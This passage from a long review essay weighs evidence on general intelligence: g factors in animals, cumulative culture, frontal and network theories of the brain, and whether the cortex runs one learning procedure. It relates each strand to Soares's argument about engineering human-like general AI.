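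| Animals | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice (many studies) | Mostly sets of five or more tasks, such as mazes and telling smells apart | One factor, typically with 30% to 40% of the variance |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 tasks | One factor, about half of it heritable |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15 tasks | Two factors and no general one |
| 24 groups of primates | 9 kinds of experiment | One factor, with about 85% of the variance |
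| 62 primate species | 5 kinds of behaviour, such as tool use and deception | One factor, with about 65% of the variance |

The two chimpanzee studies used much the same tests, so their disagreement is probably related to their statistical methods. In the study that found no general factor, the researchers decided in advance which tasks belonged together. Burkart and colleagues think this can hide a factor shared across the groups of tasks.

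The mouse studies are the most convincing, because researchers did more than calculate correlations. Mice with high scores on the general factor were also better at working out the meaning of a new item by elimination. When experimenters trained the working memory of some mice, those mice's general factor scores went up. Fear, fitness and sharp senses did not explain the results.

Large differences between species are harder to interpret, because a species with many separate modules would do well on many tests, just as one with a good general mechanism would. Burkart and colleagues consider the modular explanation unlikely, since each species would have a different set of modules to suit its way of life, and no stable ranking should appear. They also point out that the rankings follow brain size, though a specialised skill can work with very little brain tissue. However, modules could have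 evolved together if the same conditions, such as life in large groups, favoured several of them.

Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, compared individual animals instead of relying on averages from different laboratories. They analysed the scores of 99 apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks. In some tasks, the animal had to remember which cup covered a piece of food, or follow the cup as it changed places with others. In other tasks, it had to pull the cloth that had food on it, or reach around a transparent barrier instead of straight at the food. Differences between species across all the tasks accounted for 17% of the variance, effects specific to one type of task accounted for another 17%, and differences between individuals accounted for hardly any.

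Amici and colleagues conclude that primate minds are at least partly modular, but the equal percentages would just as well support the claim that they are partly general. Burkart and colleagues add that seven species are very few for this purpose, especially when four are great apes with similar abilities.

Within species, the evidence looks weaker when the studies are pooled. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations between pairs of tests, which averaged 0.185, with a margin of error from about 0.09 to 0.29. At 0.185, one test accounts for about 3% of the variance in another. They judged this rather weak support for general intelligence in animals.

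Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, objected that animal tests are unreliable and so correlate weakly even when the underlying abilities correlate strongly. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were 0.5, for example, the observed correlation of 0.185 would rise to 0.37. The objection is sound in principle, but they did not measure the tests' reliability.

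They preferred to look at how much variance the first factor explains, which came to about 30% across 12 species. This is nearly the same finding as a correlation of 0.185, although it sounds much more impressive. If five tests all correlate at 0.185, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.185 = 1.74, so the first dimension accounts for 35% of the variance. Five uncorrelated tests would give 20%. Most of the 12 species also came from data that Poirier and colleagues had published. The average is a poor guide to animals in general, since 1,144 of the 1,595 animals were mice. Among the other species, the share ranged from 17% in dogs to 65% in Australian magpies.

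Their treatment of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, is even less persuasive. An earlier study of 69 of these fish had found no general factor. Woodley of Menie and colleagues took each fish's average over four tests and reported that all four tests correlated positively with the average, which accounted for 19% of the variance. But each test is part of the average, so some positive correlation is guaranteed. Four unrelated tests would give 25%, more than they found. They do advise caution and suggest testing more fish.

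Results from other species can also depend on which tasks are included. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) tested 22 pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. They found two dimensions when they included a reaction-time task and one general dimension when they left it out. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs, but treats it as only a statistical summary until further tests show what it measures.

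Even honeybees may have a general factor of intelligence. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, reanalysed two experiments in which bees learned to connect colours or smells with sugar. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance in one experiment and 52% in the other, about as much as in humans. There were only three tasks and fewer than 30 bees per experiment, and the researchers call for replication. If the result held up, it would illustrate that a strong general factor does not imply a wide range of abilities, since bees are far less versatile than people.

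A more relevant experiment would teach animals to solve a problem in one domain and see whether they could apply the solution in another. Burkart and colleagues recommend this, and noted in 2017 that nobody had yet checked whether animals with high general factor scores are better at it. For now, the studies of mice and primates make it plausible that domain-general mechanisms are much older than humans, but they don't explain why humans are so different.

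### Accumulated culture

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, human children should outdo apes at every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were too young to read or to have been to school. All three groups did the same 16 tasks, some physical and some social. The physical tasks were about space, quantities and causes, such as finding a hidden reward after it had moved or choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included learning a solution by watching someone, following a pointing finger and working out what another person was trying to do.

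On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes 33% to 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which give them access to everything their group knows. The rest of human ability would then develop with the help of culture.

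Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the comparison was unfair because a human experimenter tested all the participants. The children were dealing with a member of their own species and the apes were not, which could have widened the gap on the social tasks in particular. The tie on the physical tasks also doesn't show that the two species have the same potential, because many of the chimpanzees were much closer to adulthood than the two-year-old children, whose brains still had years of growth ahead.

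The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives culture an even larger role in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people are not especially good at solving survival problems on their own and depend on knowledge accumulated over many generations, often without anyone understanding why it works.

One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, and leave part of it to stand for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so the other steps would seem pointless to a clever newcomer. But the remaining poison causes harm over years, and a person who skipped those steps would be unlikely to connect the illness with the cooking, so people would do better to trust tradition than to reason it out for themselves.

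Henrich also points to European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1845 Sir John Franklin's expedition set out to find a sea route through the Arctic, and ice trapped its two ships near King William Island. All the men who stayed with the expedition, more than 120, died, though Inuit families had hunted in the region for centuries. The case is an imperfect test of individual intelligence, because disease weakened the crew and even skilled hunters would have struggled to feed so many people there.

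A better case is the Inuit of north-western Greenland, who lost many of their older members to an epidemic in the 1820s. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows and arrows, and they did not reinvent them, although these tools would have helped them greatly. About forty years later, visitors from Baffin Island taught them to make these tools again. The Greenlanders' brains had not changed in the meantime, so the loss and the recovery were both due to culture.

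The same reasoning applies to the whole species. No one built a rocket for nearly all the time that people have had modern brains, so a modern brain alone is not enough to build one.

Human versatility seems to require a capable brain as well as culture. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a baby chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their slightly older son, Donald. For nine months they treated the two as similarly as they could. Gua learned some everyday tasks faster than Donald, but she never learned to speak, and Donald began to imitate her barks for food. One pair of infants is a tiny sample, but later attempts to raise apes among humans have not produced anything close to a human range of skills either. Culture can only help an animal that is able to absorb the knowledge it offers, and it also depends on individuals making discoveries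 for others to copy.

Culture and general ability may therefore have evolved together. Burkart and colleagues note that learning from others nearly always involves individual learning too, since a young animal that has watched an adult crack a nut still has to practise. Among primates and birds, species whose members learn more from one another also tend to invent more new behaviour. Burkart and colleagues suggest that a larger brain is more worthwhile for an animal with good teachers or models, because the animal more reliably uses it to gain useful skills. On this account, copying made the benefits of general intelligence outweigh its drawbacks, and more intelligent people then invented more for others to copy.

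This changes the second step of Soares's argument, which attributes the human range to the brain. Rocketry is the work of many brains over many generations, together with their books and instruments. All of these are physical, so a computer could still reproduce what they do. But the brain by itself is evidence only that a learner can become a rocket engineer after years of instruction, which is less than the argument suggests. A machine would also need instruction or some other way to gain the same knowledge, and much of what humanity has learned is already available to it in writing.

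## How the brain supports general ability

A student of rocketry needs years of instruction and a brain that can use it. One part of that brain may work on problems of every kind. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, argues that a particular set of brain regions takes part in many kinds of hard task and combines the steps of each. Aron Barbey, a neuroscientist at the University of Notre Dame, argues that general ability depends on how the whole brain is organised. Researchers mostly test these ideas by studying either the general factor, *g*, or fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

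### The multiple-demand network

Duncan calls his set of regions the multiple-demand network. Most of it lies in the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, and the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the head. The main evidence comes from functional MRI, a scan that uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate how active each part of the brain is. To map the network, researchers scanned 40 people doing easy and hard versions of seven tasks, and looked for regions more active in the hard versions. This comparison would tend to exclude a region that dealt only with words or only with shapes.

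Duncan's explanation is that hard tasks have several parts, each of which requires attention to different things. Someone making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen has to find the kettle, then a cup, then the tea, and anything that matters only for a later step is a distraction from the current one. On this view, the network picks out what the current step requires, keeps attention on it and then moves on to the next step.

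In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017) tested this with 36 people. Before each run, participants memorised either two or four rules linking a shape to a picture. For example, one shape might mean they should press a key whenever they saw a dog. They then saw a picture every second. Only one rule applied during each 29-second stretch, so the extra rules didn't add to what they had to do at that moment.

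All participants could recall the rules before and after each run. Yet with four rules instead of two, those with lower fluid reasoning scores (an average IQ of 95) missed more of the target pictures, and their multiple-demand regions responded less strongly to the pictures that mattered. The extra rules had less effect on the other group, whose average IQ was 122. So the difficulty was applying the right rule at the right time, not remembering it. The effect was small, since participants' error rates ranged only from 1% to 4%. The weaker brain response may also have resulted from losing focus instead of causing it.

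### Brain damage and reasoning

A scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. Language, for example, often activates both sides of the brain in scans, but studies of patients mostly link it to the left side (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*). Studies of brain damage, or lesions, are better evidence of what a task requires, but most have been small and their results disagree. In one of Duncan's early studies, patients with frontal damage had a large gap between their scores on a test of new problems and on a standard IQ test, which also covers vocabulary and other knowledge. Patients with damage elsewhere had no such gap, but the study included only three patients with frontal damage and five with damage elsewhere.

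Cipolotti and colleagues studied 227 patients who had had a stroke or a tumour on one side of the brain, and 165 healthy people. Everyone took 12 matrix puzzles, which show a grid of geometric figures with one missing and ask which of several options completes it. The average scores were:

| Group | People | Correct out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 165 | 8.7 |
| Left frontal damage | 69 | 7.7 |
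| Right frontal damage | 77 | 6.5 |
| Left damage outside the frontal lobe | 39 | 8.0 |
| Right damage outside the frontal lobe | 42 | 8.1 |

Only the frontal patients did significantly worse than healthy people, and those with damage on the right did worst. They did about as well as healthy people on the four easiest puzzles, so they evidently understood the task. They also named pictures nearly as well, though the study excluded anyone with serious language problems.

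These results support Duncan's emphasis on the frontal lobes, but not his claim about the multiple-demand network as a whole. The 153 patients whose injuries reached the network did not score significantly lower than the 23 whose injuries missed it. Scores also did not depend on how much the injury involved the network. Cipolotti and colleagues conclude that fluid reasoning depends on a set of mostly right frontal regions, not on a wider network.

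That conclusion may be too strong, because 23 patients is a small group for comparison. The measure of involvement was also poor for this purpose, because it was the share of the injury that lay inside the network rather than the share of the network that the injury destroyed. A tiny injury entirely inside the network would count as 100%, while one that destroyed half the network and much tissue outside it might count as 30%. When Cipolotti and colleagues analysed the parts of the network separately, damage to one part, towards the back of the right frontal lobe, did predict lower scores.

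The finding about patients with damage outside the frontal lobes calls for caution because the study excluded people with severe perceptual problems, who might well have struggled with visual puzzles. The patients also had an average of about eight months to recover, and the brain can partly compensate for an injury in that time. A safer conclusion is that frontal damage, especially on the right, impairs this kind of reasoning more than damage elsewhere does.

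### Network neuroscience theory

As an alternative, Barbey proposed in *Network Neuroscience Theory of Human Intelligence* (2017) that *g* emerges from the brain's "small-world" organisation and its ability to regroup its regions for different tasks.

The brain is arranged as a "small world", with tight local clusters and a smaller number of long connections between them. A few long connections can greatly shorten the routes across a network. If 1,000 people stood in a circle and each could talk only to the five nearest people on either side, a message to the person directly opposite would take 100 steps. Adding twenty telephone lines between random pairs would make most messages much quicker, though people would still talk mainly to their neighbours. In the brain, the local clusters allow specialised processing, and the long connections let regions combine their results without the enormous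 amount of wiring needed to connect every region to every other.

The theory also distinguishes brain states, or patterns of activity across regions, by how easy they are to reach. Recalling a familiar fact should need only an easily reached state, which strong, short connections can bring about. A new problem may need an unusual combination of regions, which is a harder state to reach. Barbey's group thinks weak, long-range connections are especially useful for reaching such states because activity can easily change how much signal they carry.

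Barbey, Ramsey Wilcox and two colleagues tested the theory in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026). The connectome is the map of the brain's connections. They combined scans of nerve fibres with scans of the resting brain's activity in 831 healthy young adults, and checked their results in a separate sample of 145. Petrova (2026) explained the findings in a news article, *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*. They supported all four of the theory's predictions:

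- **Many networks contribute.** Connections from the whole brain predicted *g* better than connections from any single network.
- **Weak connections cover long distances.** In people with higher *g*, the weak connections that predicted it tended to be longer, and the strong ones shorter.
- **Some regions act as controllers.** People with higher *g* had more regions that seemed well placed to move the brain into hard-to-reach states.
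- **Small-world organisation helps.** People with higher *g* had both more local clustering and shorter paths across the brain.

In *Ramsey Wilcox*, an interview by Our Narratives, Wilcox explains the role of this organisation by comparing the brain to plumbing. The brain's wiring is like the pipes in a house, which determine where water can go. Executive control, which directs attention and orders the steps of a task, is like the tap that someone has to turn to get the water. Wilcox also warns that the results are correlations and do not establish causes. For instance, years of demanding mental work might change a person's wiring. Weak connections are also difficult to study because programs that trace nerve fibres in scans often show connections that do not exist.

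### The size of the correlations

The best evidence on how strongly general cognitive ability is related to the brain's connections comes from Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), who analysed scans of 38,824 people aged 26 to 84 in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*. They divided each brain into 85 regions and measured 818 connections between them in three ways: how many fibres the scan traced, how coherently the fibres ran, and how freely water moved along them, with freer movement tending to be a sign of poorer condition.

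The links with *g* involved every lobe and several deep brain structures. Depending on the measure, 73% to 85% of regions and 40% to 53% of connections had a statistically significant link. But a sample this large can reveal very weak relationships. With 20,000 people, researchers can usually detect even a correlation of 0.02, which corresponds to only 0.04% of the variance.

The typical standardised effects for measures of the whole network were 0.18 for the number of fibres, 0.13 for their coherence and −0.08 for the movement of water. Effects for single regions and connections were mostly smaller. A standardised effect of 0.2 means that people who are one standard deviation above average on the brain measure are, on average, 0.2 standard deviations above average on *g*, which is 3 points on an IQ scale.

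A correlation of 0.2 means that the brain measure and *g* share about 4% of their variance (0.2 squared). At that correlation, someone in the top half on the brain measure has only about a 56% chance of being in the top half on *g*.

Combining all 818 connections improves the prediction of *g* somewhat. Buchanan and colleagues used one part of their sample to work out how much weight to give each connection, then predicted *g* for 18,642 other people. The predictions correlated with actual scores at 0.13 to 0.26, so they accounted for at most 7% of the variance. Most participants had taken only short touchscreen tests, which probably lowered the correlations.

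Brain size may account for much of the strongest result, because larger brains have more fibres for a scan to trace. The number of fibres correlated with brain volume at 0.80. When Buchanan and colleagues corrected for the size of each region, the average effect for a region fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They suggest that larger brains help partly by providing more long-distance wiring. That is possible, but brain volume alone correlates with *g* at about 0.3 in other studies, so it is not obvious that we learn much more from counting fibres than from measuring size. The other two measures were almost independent of brain size, which makes them better evidence that the condition of the wiring also matters.

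### Failed replications

The idea that more intelligent people have more efficient brain networks became popular partly through small studies, one of the earliest with only 19 participants. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, looked for such links in four separate samples totalling more than 2,000 people. They used scans of the resting brain and treated two regions as connected to the extent that their activity rose and fell together.

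*g* was not significantly related to the whole network's efficiency or small-worldness in any of the four samples, but it was related to local clustering in two of them. The regions that best predicted *g* in one sample generally did not help predict it in the others.

A larger study of 5,937 children and 847 adults, led by Fiona Molloy and Chandra Sripada, had a similar result for the brain as a whole. Petrova (2026) reported in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* that none of its nine whole-brain measures, including efficiency and small-worldness, had a meaningful relationship with general ability. Measures of individual regions did much better, and 15 of the 16 types tested in the children predicted ability. The strongest predictor was how well a region was connected to others in its own community. Stronger connections of this kind went with higher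 ability in some regions and lower ability in others, so averaging over the whole brain would have hidden the pattern.

This conflicts with the small-world result from Barbey's group. Differences between the people studied are unlikely to be the reason, because the group's 831 young adults, Molloy and Sripada's 847 adults and one of Metzen and colleagues' samples all came from the Human Connectome Project. The methods may explain it, since Barbey's group combined nerve fibres with resting activity, whereas the other two teams used resting activity alone. The combined method might be more accurate, but a result that depends on how the network is drawn needs more support before anyone builds a theory of intelligence on it.

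The theory of controller regions predicts that two measures matter for different abilities. *Modal controllability*, which is how well a region can move the brain into hard-to-reach states, should matter most for fluid reasoning. *Average controllability*, which concerns easy-to-reach states, should matter most for acquired knowledge. Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026) tested this in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* with 945 people, also from the Human Connectome Project. Each measure predicted fluid reasoning and vocabulary about equally well. Both also did about as well as a much simpler measure, the total strength of a region's connections.

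Under the standard formulas, a region's modal controllability depends only on the sum of the squares of its own connection strengths, not on where those connections lead. Its average controllability depends almost entirely on the same sum. Suppose one region has connections of 0.5 and 0.1, and another has two connections of 0.3. The sums of squares are 0.26 and 0.18, so the second region has the higher modal controllability. Both measures are therefore poor evidence that a region can steer the whole brain, even if they correlate with *g*. Ng and colleagues did not test whether reaching a difficult brain state takes more mental effort, so that part of the theory remains open.

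The most modest of the four predictions, that differences in *g* are related to many parts of the brain, is the best supported. *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* (Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2025) also describes the evidence for the theory as limited.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Cipolotti and colleagues' study of patients and Buchanan and colleagues' study of brain scans answer different questions, though their findings seem at first to conflict. The patients' results suggest that reasoning depends on one area of the brain, while the scans suggest that it depends on nearly all of them.

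A lesion study can show that a task requires a brain region, while correlations in healthy people show only which brain features vary with their scores. Like colour vision in the puzzle with coloured triangles, the right frontal lobe could be essential for matrix puzzles even if it explained almost none of the differences in healthy people's scores. The general condition of the brain's wiring could also explain some of those differences even if no single small injury did much harm.

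The studies also measured different things. Cipolotti and colleagues used only matrix puzzles, whereas Buchanan and colleagues estimated *g* from varied tests, including tests of memory and speed. Since these tests make different demands, one would expect a score that combines them to be related to more of the brain than a score from matrix puzzles alone.

The two accounts can also fit together. Wilcox describes hubs in the frontal and parietal lobes that change which regions they communicate with, depending on whether a person is recalling something or attending to their surroundings. Duncan's network is supposed to do much the same. Thiele and colleagues scanned 67 people while they solved matrix puzzles, and found that in those who scored higher, certain frontal and parietal regions had connections spread more evenly across different networks. The correlations for these regions were between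 0.41 and 0.48, though the strongest correlations found in a small sample usually overestimate the true ones.

*Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* proposes that each task draws on a temporary group of brain regions and that these groups overlap heavily. This resembles Thomson's explanation of the general factor, in which tests correlate because they share some elements. If certain frontal and parietal regions belonged to more groups than other regions, they would be active in many hard tasks without containing a general ability.

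The two accounts are incompatible only in their extreme versions. If general ability depended on the whole network and every region mattered equally, frontal damage should not have been worse than damage elsewhere. If it were located entirely in a few frontal regions, it would be hard to explain why so many other connections are related to *g*. Researchers could test the accounts better by giving a full set of mental tests to patients with injuries in many different parts of the brain. They could then measure how much of the multiple-demand network each patient had lost, and how much longer the injury had made the paths between the remaining regions.

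### What an engineer could copy

A perfect copy of the multiple-demand network alone would have no steps to put together. Wilcox points out that even a maths puzzle requires vision to read the numbers, working memory to hold them, long-term memory for the rules and executive control to order the steps. In Barbey's theory, general ability is even less of a separate component, because it depends on a pattern of connections, which does nothing without the regions it connects.

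The brain still shows that a physical system can solve problems in a great many domains, and Soares's argument depends on this. But it is weak evidence that engineers could find one component to copy and improve. The closest candidate is whatever selects and orders the steps of a task. Improving it might help a system with many problems, but only if the system already had the other abilities those problems require.

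The interview with Wilcox also suggests that AI developers may not reach human-like general intelligence just by scaling up specialised abilities, if human intelligence comes from how the whole brain is organised. The studies so far cannot establish this, because they explain only a small part of the differences between people and do not show what the design shared by all human brains contributes. A machine with a quite different design might also be able to do the same work.

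## Whether the cortex uses one learning procedure

Brain regions that do different jobs might still have learned them in the same way. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs roughly the same procedure, and that areas differ mainly in what they connect to. On this hypothesis, the visual cortex handles sight because it receives signals from the eyes. If it had received signals from the ears instead, starting at birth, it would have learned to handle sound.

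A uniform cortex would help explain how people master things that none of their ancestors did. A module works only on the kind of problem it evolved to solve, but a patch of cortex that could learn from any input could learn to read contracts or circuit diagrams. Uniformity would also support Soares's idea of a short list of key insights, since engineers would have to find one learning procedure instead of separate ones for vision, speech and planning. But even with a perfect understanding of the cortex, engineers would still have to copy several mechanisms elsewhere in the brain. The cerebellum has most of the brain's nerve cells, and deeper structures produce hunger, fear and other motives.

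In *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* (2014), the psychologist Gary Marcus gives the reasons for the hypothesis before arguing against it. Most of the cortex has six layers, and the areas for language and vision look much more alike than their functions would suggest. Changing a few parameters of a single simulated circuit can also make it behave quite differently. And in one study of the rodent cortical area for touch, researchers could predict about 75% of the variation in how cells connected just from the types of cell present. This shows that cortical wiring follows rules, but because the study covered only one area, it doesn't show that the rules are the same everywhere.

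The visual cortex is in nearly the same place in everyone, probably because genes determine where the signals go. This could be true even if any other patch of cortex could do the same job. Most signals from the senses reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* (Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues, 2025), a review of how these connections develop, describes how genes and spontaneous waves of activity in the thalamus start to lay out separate routes for sight, touch and hearing before an animal has used any of these senses. More frequent waves also make the matching area of cortex larger.

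Comparisons between species are consistent with this. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* shows the brains of a mouse, a bat and an opossum, whose cortices are about the same size. The areas for touch, hearing and sight have similar relative positions in all three, but the mouse has a large area for touch, including touch from its whiskers, and the echolocating bat has a large area for hearing. In an opossum that lost its eyes at birth, the visual area is smaller, and hearing and touch use part of the space it would normally occupy.

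### The rewired ferrets

The most famous evidence that the cortex uses one learning procedure comes from ferrets whose eyes sent signals to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT developed the method. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur operated on ferrets one day after birth (*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, 2000). They destroyed a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eyes normally end and cut off the auditory part of the thalamus from its usual input. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. The researchers left its connections to the auditory cortex intact, so the auditory cortex received visual signals as it developed.

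Roe, Pallas and colleagues had already studied how single cells in the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets respond to visual input (*Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, 1992). Sharma and Sur's team wanted to know how the cells were organised. In normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular angle. Cells tuned to the same angle sit together, and the angle changes gradually around certain points, like the blades of a pinwheel. When the rewired ferrets had grown up, the team showed them stripes at various angles and recorded activity in the auditory cortex. They also injected dye at single spots to see which other cells connected to those spots.

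| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | no response to stripes |
| Clusters of cells connected to one spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Length of the connected region | 4.8 mm | 4.0 mm | 3.2 mm |

Cells in the rewired cortex were as selective about angles as cells in normal visual cortex, but the map was less orderly. Visual input had therefore changed the wiring within the auditory cortex as well as its activity, but had not made it identical to visual cortex. Sharma and colleagues take the remaining differences as a sign that there are limits to what input can change. That may be right, but the input also differed, because most of the rerouted fibres came from a different type of eye cell than the fibres that normally supply the visual cortex. The maps also came from only four rewired and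 three normal animals.

A map does not show that an animal can use it, so Sarah Pallas, then in Sur's laboratory, started an experiment to find out, and Laurie von Melchner completed it. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the design. The experimenters rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go left when they showed a light to the normal side and right when they played a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went left, though they should have gone right if they took the light for a sound. They therefore grouped the signal with lights, although nobody can be sure from this what they experienced.

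To check whether the ferrets were using what was left of the normal visual pathway, the experimenters destroyed the visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side, and performance hardly changed. When they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals became much worse at detecting the light but could still detect sounds, presumably with the other side of the brain. So the ferrets had been using the rewired auditory cortex to detect the light. According to the Pallas Lab, however, later experiments found that rewired auditory cortex was worse at processing sound.

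### New abilities or old ones

In *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), two neuroscientists accept these results but think that most people have misread them. They distinguish ordinary plasticity, in which experience strengthens or weakens existing connections, from reorganisation, in which an area takes on a new role. They require three things for true reorganisation:

- The area receives a new kind of input.
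- It performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal animal.
- The new input and computation make a difference to behaviour.

The ferrets met the first requirement, though only through surgery, and the map of angles seems to meet the second. But the ferrets only had to notice a light and tell it from a sound, which they could do without any information about angles. Nobody showed that the new map did anything useful. Auditory cortex already detects signals in normal animals, so Makin and Krakauer conclude that it applied this existing ability to a new input. They think cortex in general draws on capacities it already has.

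The critics are right about the test with lights and sounds, but the ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than through a normal one. This takes more than noticing a light, but it doesn't show that the ferrets used the map of angles, so the main objection still holds in a narrower form.

The objection weakens Mountcastle's hypothesis less than one might expect. Sur's team suggested that the main areas for the different senses perform similar operations on whatever they receive, and Makin and Krakauer quote this with approval. Mountcastle proposed more or less the same thing, at least for those areas. If visual and auditory cortex already run the same procedure, an area doesn't have to change its procedure to process a new sense. It is unclear how far the similarity extends. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows whether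 the ferret experiment would have worked if the visual signals had gone to the frontal cortex, which has a different structure.

They also point to babies who have a stroke around the time of birth. Most have lifelong disabilities, though they should recover well if any patch of cortex could learn any job. Some develop normal language after damage on the left side, but they mostly use the matching areas on the right, which take part in language in healthy people too. This is evidence against the idea that all patches of cortex are interchangeable. It is weaker evidence against a common learning procedure, because strokes often destroy long-distance wiring as well, and an area cannot learn from signals that don't reach it.

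### Blindness and deafness

Blindness from birth is a more natural test because it involves no surgical rewiring. The visual cortex of blind people becomes active when they read Braille. In one experiment, briefly disrupting this area with magnetic pulses to the back of the head doubled the number of reading errors. Other studies found activity there during language, number and memory tasks. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny concluded that at birth human cortical areas can take on a broad range of unrelated mental functions.

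Makin and Krakauer are not convinced that other functions take over the visual cortex in blind people. The effects of magnetic pulses spread beyond the spot where experimenters apply them. The activity is mostly in higher visual areas, which process objects and motion instead of simple edges, and some of these areas also respond to touch and sound in sighted people. They also seem to keep their usual functions. For example, one region responds when sighted people see body parts and when blind people feel the shape of a hand. Surgeons have also removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who had them from birth. The children could see some things immediately and were susceptible to visual illusions, which would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex. However, a little light may have got through the cataracts.

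Experiments on deaf cats can establish causes more directly, because researchers can switch off a patch of cortex by cooling it. Cats born deaf were better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision and at detecting motion. Cooling an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage in locating things, and cooling a nearby area removed their advantage in detecting motion. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first reach the cortex, made no difference. In another study, switching off a visual area left deaf and hearing cats equally unable to do a visual task, so the auditory cortex could not replace basic visual processing.

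An area that normally locates sounds had thus come to locate sights. This is evidence against the view that an area's input alone determines what it does. It is compatible with Mountcastle's hypothesis, which concerns connections in general. The area presumably still sent its output to the same places, including circuits that turn the head, and these outgoing connections might be why it still located things.

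The deaf cats also raise a problem for Makin and Krakauer, who explain such cases by the strengthening of existing inputs. Barone, Lacassagne and Kral (2013), in *Reorganization of the Connectivity of Cortical Field DZ in Congenitally Deaf Cat*, traced the connections of two auditory areas and found non-auditory inputs in deaf cats that they did not find in hearing ones. Some of the input may therefore be new, but that would not establish that it leads to new computations.

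The human brain may be less able to accept new inputs than the brains of some animals. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery in congenitally blind humans* reviews cases in which signals from other senses reach the visual part of the thalamus, as in blind mole rats. This did not happen in mice that lost their eyes just after birth, perhaps because activity in the eyes before birth had a lasting effect. A brain-scan study of people blind from birth also found no sign of such signals in the visual thalamus, although their visual cortex did respond to other senses.

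### Before and after amputation

The cortex also contains a map of the body, with the hand area close to the face area. In a classic series of experiments, after monkeys lost all feeling in an arm, touching the face activated the hand area. Many textbooks give this as proof that body parts mapped nearby take over unused cortex.

Part of the apparent takeover can come from how researchers draw the maps. They usually label each spot with the body part that activates it most. Suppose a spot responds to the index finger with a strength of 10 and to the middle finger with a strength of 6, so its label is "index finger". If the index finger is numb and the researchers leave it out, the label changes to "middle finger", although the response to the middle finger is still 6. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment in which an injection numbed one finger and its neighbours seemed to take over its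 area. The researchers got a statistically identical map from scans made before the injection by leaving that finger out.

Most studies of amputees have compared them with other people, so they could not show what had changed in any individual. For *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), Schone, Maimon-Mor, Makin and colleagues scanned three adults twice before a planned amputation and several times afterwards, in one case up to five years later. The participants moved their fingers and lips, and after the operation they tried to move the missing fingers, which they could still feel.

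The maps of the hand and lips stayed largely the same, and the lips did not spread into the hand area. The researchers trained a computer program on the scans from before the operation to identify which finger a person was moving. In the final scans, it identified movements of the missing fingers with about 90% accuracy for two participants and 67% for the third, well above chance for all three. Another 26 people, who had lost an arm 23.5 years earlier on average, had similar maps. The patterns for individual fingers may have become slightly less distinct, but there was no sign that the lips had taken over the hand area.

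The sample was only three people, but comparing each person with their own earlier scans makes up for much of that. The result is strong evidence against large-scale takeover in adults. It is weaker evidence about the learning procedure, because a procedure that was flexible in infancy could have produced a map that hardly changes later. Schone and colleagues note that another study did find remapping in children. The hand area also still had some input, since the participants' attempts to move their missing fingers activated it.

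### How much the areas differ

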